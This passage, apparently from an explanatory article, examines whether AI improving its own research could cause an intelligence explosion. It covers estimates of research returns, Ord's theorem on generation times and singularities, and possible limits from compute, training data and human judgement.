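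Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, which at a rate of 15 percent doubles the effective research effort. When r is 1, twice the effort is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time. A higher rate would make the next doubling faster, so 15 percent is the threshold.

One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

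Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work on software by itself. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 2026 system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

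With these figures, the product is about 0.56, so each doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as effective. Research would have to become twice as effective to keep up the pace, and growth in chips and staff makes up the difference.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people judging their own productivity. Also, being faster at engineering tasks does not speed up research by the same amount, because part of the work is waiting for experiments. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those were the true gains over the same 16 points, each point would correspond to a gain of only 2 to 4 percent.

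Other errors could push the result above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below their estimate of 9. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, r is lower and the threshold is higher. AI companies have not published how much of their research budget they spend on running AI, so outsiders can't calculate this correction.

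The 9 percent is also an average over a period when the effect was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an extreme case, the last eight of the 16 points might have produced the whole fourfold gain. Each of those eight would then be worth about 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

With these uncertainties, the calculation can't establish which side of the threshold AI is on. It suggests that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the past two years, but it doesn't rule out a change in the next two. In a note for METR, two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

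This result is consistent with the finding that r might be above 1. In the software-only models, AI does all the research, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce by assumption. The loop can be too weak to keep progress speeding up today, when AI does part of the work, and become strong enough when AI does all of it.

### Naam's sceptical estimate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and science-fiction author, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that large increases in AI's measured output bring sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to prevent a slowdown.

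Naam bases his chart of the loop's strength on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger to keep speeding up. Much of the difference from Naam's estimate could come from the estimate of how much AI helps researchers. With the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's survey, the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. Both estimates imply that the loop is currently too weak, but they differ greatly on how much AI would have to improve to change that.

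*Lossy self-improvement* makes a related argument. It predicts that friction will build up as companies add more AI agents and compute, with the agents increasingly repeating one another's work, which would mean a low λ in Jones's equation. It also predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Linear growth in algorithmic efficiency itself would be an extreme outcome, since it requires p to be about 0. If λ is 0.6, r would have to be about 0.4, the bottom of the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. But linear growth in an index score would not be unusual, because exponential growth in efficiency already appears as a straight line on the ECI.

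The choice of axes also weakens Naam's argument that the data show no signs of runaway acceleration. He measures progress partly with the ECI, on which even accelerating growth can look nearly straight. Suppose efficiency initially doubles in nine months and p is 1.05, so that the equation leads to a singularity. After ten doublings, which would take more than six years, the line on the index would be only about 40 percent steeper than at the start. Because new models arrive at irregular intervals, such a slight bend would be easy to miss in a year or two of data, though a much stronger loop would show up sooner.

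This objection doesn't affect estimates of the loop's strength. If each point on the index were twice as large, AI would gain half as many points from the same improvement in algorithms, but each point would add twice as much to research. The product of the two stays the same, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Naam's figure of five to ten therefore depends on how much AI helps researchers, not on the scale of his graph.

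Naam is sceptical about the loop but still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. In an introduction to his essay, the host of the blog that published it was undecided about the singularity but expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, with or without one.

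## Growth that speeds up without reaching a singularity

Growth can speed up forever and still be finite on every date, as Ord showed in August 2026. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, any exponent above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, where A becomes infinite on some date, but this is a peculiarity of that equation. Once a model includes the time it takes to build each new AI system, growth that speeds up but stays finite becomes the normal result, and a singularity becomes much harder to reach.

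### Faster than any exponential

Ord's simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate equals log A. The rate is 100 percent per unit of time when A is 2.7 and 1,000 percent when A is about 22,000. It eventually exceeds any fixed rate, so A overtakes every exponential.

Adding up the time that successive doublings take shows why A never becomes infinite. The table compares this equation, starting from A = 2, with the p = 1.5 case of the growth equation, starting from A = 1.

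| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A^1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 2 |
| dA/dt = A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Infinite |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into 2 units of time. In the bottom row, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units. Those times also shrink toward zero, but too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A million doublings take about 14 units of time, and a billion take about 21.

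The same reasoning gives a test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value upward. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) also uses this test.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had also tested which assumptions lead to a singularity, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. Moravec considered the multiplying effect too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete,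 and tried weaker assumptions. Growth was exponential when computing power was proportional to knowledge, but there was again a singularity when it was proportional to the square of knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a case between exponential growth and a singularity. Under the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x grows as an exponential of an exponential, with no singularity. Squaring the term in brackets produces a singularity.

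Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity, partly because he thought infinite knowledge impossible in a finite world. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he argued that a network's value to each of its n users rises with log n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. Ord suggests a similar mechanism for AI, in which each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers because they learn a little from one another. He finds this plausible but fragile, because growth could easily fall outside this narrow range if researchers also duplicate one another's work or if ideas become harder to find.

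### Ord's theorem on generation time

In a differential equation, every gain in ability immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after somebody has used it to train a model. Ord compares this to the howl that occurs when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, the steps may last months or years. Ord calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time.

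Suppose each generation takes one year and a system with ability A builds a successor with ability A + A². Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. There is no singularity, because only a finite number of generations come before any date and each adds a finite amount. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the yearly process has produced only its first successor.

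The growth is still very fast, with ability doubling in 12 months at first and about once a month on average by the fifth year. So the doubling time can shrink toward zero without a singularity.

Ord then lets the generation time vary. His theorem states that ability has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Ability grows without bound, so that enough generations take it past any finite level.

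If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations come before any given date, and they can't produce infinite ability. If ability has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations can't take it past that bound. But if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability has no upper bound, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date and take ability past every finite level.

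Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the generations last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity however much each system improves on the last. If the nth generation instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 101 years, and there is a singularity even if the nth system adds only 1/n to ability. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the generations shorten, and little on the size of each improvement.

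### Solomonoff's example

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) proposed an early model in which the cycle shortens. He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, counting AI systems. Once AI labour equalled human labour, the cost would halve every two years. With a fixed yearly budget for AI, his equations reach infinity after about 5, 11 or just over 21 years, depending on whether the budget is large, a tenth of that or a hundredth of that.

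Ord simplifies the model by assuming that AI does all the work, which gives the same timetable as Yudkowsky's speed explosion. Successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Computers are 8 times as fast after three and a half years and 1,024 times as fast about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. Both of Ord's conditions hold, so the model still reaches a singularity when growth comes in generations instead of continuously.

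Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. If the first generation takes two years and the nth works n² times as fast, the total is about 3.3 years. If the nth works only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

Solomonoff, like later modellers, expected the equations to fail before that date. He was more confident that AI could multiply the effective size of the computer-science community by 100 within about 11 years.

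### A floor on the length of the cycle

A singularity is impossible if the generation time can't fall below some minimum. Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and every later cycle 1.5 months. Each cycle multiplies ability by 1.5. The table compares this with a version in which each cycle always takes half as long as the one before.

| Month | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
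|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles completed with the floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Ability with the floor | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 38 | 195 |
| Ability without the floor | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | Diverges | – | – |

The two versions are identical for the first 22 months. At month 24, ability is infinite in the version without the floor and only 7.6 times its starting level in the other. But an hour before the singularity, ability in the version without the floor has risen only about 290-fold. All further growth comes from cycles that last an hour or less, which is too short to train a large model or run a long experiment.

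Ord considers a floor very likely. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Finding a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model, but a better scaffold is only a small part of a better AI system. If the model stays the same, such improvements should soon run out.

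This is an engineering judgement, not part of the theorem, and the gain depends heavily on the level of the floor. In the same example, a floor of 3 months gives a 26-fold gain after three years, while a floor of 0.75 months (about three weeks) gives a gain of almost 7,500-fold. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

### The phases of an explosion

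If there is a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the example with a 1.5-month floor, ability grows 1.5-fold in the first year and almost 26-fold in the third. Growth speeds up only in the second phase, and an observer who extrapolated from that part of the curve might predict a singularity just before growth settled at a constant rate.

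The third phase is exponential only if each generation multiplies ability by about the same factor. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead, ability grows linearly. If the factor keeps growing, as in the A + A² example, ability grows faster than exponentially even after the generation time has reached its floor.

Ord lists several possible ceilings, some far lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Available resources set a lower ceiling, since our solar system has only one star. Sandberg notes that the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. Growth that depends on resources must therefore eventually become slower than exponential.

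Growth could reach other limits much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely write down. The process could also stall because the AI system that started it was too limited. On Ord's account, an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the nearly perfect mind that discussions of it often assume it would produce, and two explosions that started from different systems could end at different levels.

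There may also be a limit on the speed of progress. Jafari and colleagues derive such limits from electrical power, cooling and the rate at which computers can move data. For example, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only so many bits per second. A cap on how much ability AI can gain in a month would make growth at most linear, and a cap on its percentage growth rate would make growth at most exponential, so neither would allow a singularity.

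### Why past growth cannot reveal a singularity

Ord warns that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether a singularity lies ahead without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. In the table of doubling times, the second and third doublings take almost exactly as long under A^1.5 as under A log A, although only A^1.5 leads to a singularity. Slow progress can also give way to faster progress later, and fast progress to slower.

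Ord gives the example of ability growing by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. If this pattern continued for a year, ability would rise about 310-fold. If it continued forever, the growth rate would rise without limit, but there would still be no singularity.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They propose that AI developers track the elasticity of progress, the percentage by which progress speeds up when ability rises by 1 percent, and use it to judge whether runaway growth is possible. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence of accelerating growth, as Ord accepts. But the elasticity also depends on where the scale of ability starts. For example, if the speed of progress always equals ability, the elasticity is exactly 1. If we then add one point to every ability score, the elasticity at an original score of 1 becomes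 2, although nothing about the AI has changed. Jafari and colleagues set their scale to zero on a reference date, so a different date would give a different elasticity.

Their physical limits are a better way to rule out a singularity, because they don't require extrapolating a trend. But ruling out a singularity doesn't show that growth will be slow enough to be safe.

### Singularities that depend on the measure

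Some changes of measure can remove a singularity, though taking the logarithm can't. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 10 percent of its tasks, and developers reduce that share by one percentage point a month.

| Month | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Average number of tasks per failure | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite |

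Accuracy rises in a straight line and stops at 100 percent. The number of tasks per failure follows 100/(10 − t), which has a singularity at month 10. Both rows describe the same system. Perfect accuracy may be hard to achieve, but it isn't paradoxical, so the number of tasks per failure could reach infinity. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole. The first mathematical description of black holes had a singularity there, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

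METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, its horizon would be infinite only when that chance fell to zero. An infinite horizon would show that the model could reliably do tasks like those in METR's collection at any length. But the model might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new, so the horizon would not show that it was better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power. Algorithmic efficiency could also go to infinity without producing broadly superhuman AI.

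Very high general intelligence might not be enough either. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord compared a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. The system might be the best candidate for any entry-level job and still lack the experience and relationships needed to run a large company. He guessed that reaching senior level could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could shorten the wait by pooling their experience, but they could not learn from events that had not happened yet.

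### Growth too fast for institutions

Ord told Wiblin that AI's work on improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, although he finds one credible. Given his theorem, a singularity is less likely, but the transition could still be abrupt. Even a single, lasting tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress, at the earlier pace, every year.

Solomonoff worried about the same thing in 1985. He listed the major advances of the previous hundred years, including aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that people would have to deal with new problems far faster than their institutions are designed to. According to an introduction to the paper, a century's worth of technological progress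 could take a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI doesn't improve its own software.

Ord adds that larger improvements from one model to the next would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much bigger advantage. In the example with a 1.5-month floor, if a government took a year to pass a law on AI, the systems it regulated would at first be 1.5 times as capable as those it had studied. By the third year, they would be almost 26 times as capable.

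## Whether computing power, data or people would limit the speed-up

In a software-only intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research grows while the stock of chips stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this workforce could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's day, and if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the workforce would be two million, while the leading companies employ thousands.

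A workforce 1,000 times as large might do much less than 1,000 times as much research. It would share the same chips for its experiments, it might run short of useful training data, and it might still need people for decisions that AI handles badly.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Researchers and compute would be substitutes if careful thought could replace most experiments, and complements if every idea needed a large test run.

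Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. If K is research compute and L is research labour, a common version gives research effort F as

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the same for every mix of K and L. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to salaries, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = √(KL). The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed at 1.

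| σ | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30.3 | 266 | 250,500 | None |

When σ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers only doubles research effort, and adding more researchers barely raises it further. The same increase multiplies effort 266-fold when σ is 2, and effort keeps growing as more researchers are added.

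If research effort has an upper limit, acceleration eventually ends, because each discovery is harder than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion when AI can do all the research and compute stays fixed. The conditions depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as research advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

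### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they could check how strongly companies shifted towards it.

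Their baseline version measures research compute in ordinary units of computation and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Their alternative version counts near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

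The two versions differ on whether experiments had become cheaper relative to salaries. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to salaries while the largest training run grows 1,000-fold. An experiment of fixed size becomes ten times cheaper, but one that grows with the largest run becomes 100 times more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If experiments had become cheaper, it looks as though companies chose to replace labour with compute, whereas if experiments had become more expensive, it looks as though companies had to keep paying for compute because labour could not replace it.

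The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so in the alternative version experiments per employee vary only with staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used about 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs used 10 percent.

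The baseline estimate of 2.58 also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell to 0.89, just low enough to make the inputs complements. But with equal weights, that value would still allow research effort to rise about 300-fold before it reached its limit. Early in an explosion, it therefore matters much less whether σ is slightly above or below 1 than whether it is close to zero.

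### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck using an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that elasticity would cap research at about six times its current pace, however many AI researchers were added. Tom Davidson disputes this comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

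Davidson adds that economies adapt to whatever is plentiful. A factory with too many workers for its machines gains little from them at first, but over decades people invent production methods that make use of the extra workers. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments early, design better ones, and improve every part of the software. For these reasons Davidson thinks it implausible that the cap is below ten times the current pace. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the cap at 32 times the current pace or higher.

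This is a judgement informed by talks with AI researchers, not a measurement, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap. He also says that values in this range would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a large difference well before then. With 1,000 times as many researchers, research effort is 10 when σ is 0.83 and 32 when σ is 1.

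Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs grow together, it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. Sceptics reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because developers use the same improvements to train more capable models.

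Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips in that time, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet progress did not slow. This reply has force, but the number of researchers also rose steeply in those years and could have made up for the missing experiments. Testimony from Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also supports the sceptic. He has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already make some useful predictions from very small experiments.

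If small experiments are informative enough, a shortage of compute for research would only lower the peak of an intelligence explosion. If experiments must grow along with the largest models, the shortage would stop acceleration early or prevent it. Neither outcome would keep AI below human level, because companies are still adding chips and could continue to run more experiments and train better models at about the present pace.

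### Improvements that work only at large scale

Compute may also limit progress in a way that better experiments can't fix, because some algorithmic improvements save a lot of compute only in large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that took larger training runs. The Transformer's advantage grew with the larger runs, although neither design had changed.

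Another example is the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. It works about as well as the earlier rule in small runs, but better in large ones. But changes to details such as the activation function, a simple calculation inside the network, helped about equally at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of that gain, measured in doublings.

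Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses somewhat different figures from the same research to estimate what would have happened without larger training runs. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with growing runs, but would have risen only 155-fold at a fixed size, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Even this slower rate depends almost entirely on the invention of the Transformer, and later progress at a fixed size was slower still.

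Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that software progress may depend on training compute. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually credit past software gains to research effort, either alone or combined with experiments. But AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat any gains that came from larger training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which AI capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

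They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide because developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that work well in large runs. AI researchers who knew that compute would stay fixed could look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories with few chips already do. Ho accepts that finding such methods is possible but thinks it is probably hard, since otherwise people would have found more of them already.

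Forethought adds that scale-dependence could make a later explosion more likely, because each increase in compute makes it possible to discover methods that were useless or invisible before. If an explosion began with much larger training runs than today's, there might be many unexplored improvements left to find, even if the supply of chips did not grow during it.

The evidence for scale-dependence is also limited because it comes from small models. The largest that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Epoch AI notes that applying the conclusions to leading models means extrapolating to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale-dependence does.

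Scale-dependence is still the limit most likely to stop self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is sceptical of other limits but accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving would reduce Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues give as 1.2 to 1.9, to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for acceleration. But Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction of this kind, so halving it would count the same problem twice.

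Ho gives about a 15 percent chance that software could advance 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson gives 10 to 40 percent for a very similar outcome without new hardware, so their forecasts differ less than their arguments. If Ho is right that computing power is the bottleneck, AI could still become broadly superhuman through larger training runs, but the pace would depend on how quickly companies could buy chips and build data centres.

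### Training data

Forethought distinguishes three possible data shortages. AI could run short of more of the same material (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality) or examples of skills missing from the data (coverage).

A shortage of text could slow the ordinary scaling of models more than it slows a software-only explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But software progress partly consists of learning the same skills from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

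The quality of training data becomes harder to improve once AI surpasses people. Developers now filter out poor text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build training exercises from software that people have written. None of these methods can supply examples better than the best human work. Beyond that point, AI must produce its own examples, for instance by thinking at length about a problem and then training on the best answer. AI already does this in fields such as mathematics, where it can check its answers.

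A less obvious limit is the shortage of material about new methods. Language models are good at working with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that needs many examples won't learn the new method from a single paper. AI might then match people at research on old methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls the extra resources needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

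Forethought argues that handicaps such as poor data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would take 12 months, nine months and just under seven months. If poor data made each take 50 percent longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about ten months, and each would still take three-quarters as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole explosion.

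The argument depends on data work lengthening every step by the same factor. If the factor grew from one step to the next, the delay could cancel the acceleration. For example, if data work multiplied the length of the three steps by 1.5, 2.1 and 2.9, they would take 18, 19 and 20 months. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant factor, since every new method starts without a library of human writing, but nobody has measured it.

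Data could matter more for how broad AI's abilities become, since feedback in fields such as biology is slow and costly. Forethought expects an explosion to produce learning methods that need no more examples than people do. It points out that the same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

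Companies might refuse to hand over such records, because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought expects them to accept high payments, or contracts that keep the resulting AI for their own use. This seems more plausible in competitive industries than in hospitals or courts, where the law restricts what people may share. A shortage of data would therefore probably delay broadly superhuman AI for longer than it delayed acceleration in AI research, because AI could be far ahead of people in fields where its work can be checked while it was still learning the others.

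### Human judgement

If AI can do only part of the research, the rest can go only as fast as people can do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Automation frees people to concentrate on those tasks, but the gain is limited. If a share h of the tasks needs people, research capacity can be at most (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the same people could achieve without AI. Here σ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another.

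| Share of tasks that needs people | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 130,000 |

Tadepalli uses the value 0.61. The middle column matches Thorstad's warning that if a tenth of a process is not improved, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The last column shows how much higher the maximum speed-up is when extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for the shortage of people.

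In this model, AI never automates the last task, but acceleration can continue if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Making AI more efficient can't replace automating more tasks, just as adding first-year students can't replace a great researcher. Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself either, because it spreads the same compute over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each, and both rates must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty around both. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations.

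That figure is probably too high as an overall forecast, because the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. The model may also overestimate automation. Tadepalli infers how quickly AI is taking over research tasks from the growth of METR's time horizon, which treats longer tasks as harder, but some of the hardest decisions in research take little time. An expert might take five minutes to choose which of two experiments should get a month of a company's chips.

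Researchers call this ability "taste", and AI is improving at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. They also report a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to human labour fell much more slowly. AI may therefore be good at choosing between options that people have set out but worse than people at finding a new direction when the obvious ideas run out.

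If only people could ever do some research tasks, those tasks would eventually stop the acceleration, although research might first become hundreds of times faster. If AI gradually took over those tasks, the need for human judgement would only delay the intelligence explosion. In the meantime, AI could still surpass people at nearly all intellectual work if it were worse than them only at choosing research directions. It could not become broadly superhuman while it also lacked judgement in law, medicine and management, but once it gained the missing judgement, people would no longer limit AI research.

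## Forecasting models of the take-off and the pace each predicts

AI companies will probably automate their research one task at a time, so any acceleration should begin years before AI can do the whole job. Forecasters agree on this, but their estimates of how long the process will take range from months to decades.

### How automating one task at a time spreads the acceleration

Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks that people do one after another, each taking a day. If AI does 50, 90 or 99 of them in almost no time, the tasks left to people limit the speed-up to 2, 10 or 100 times.

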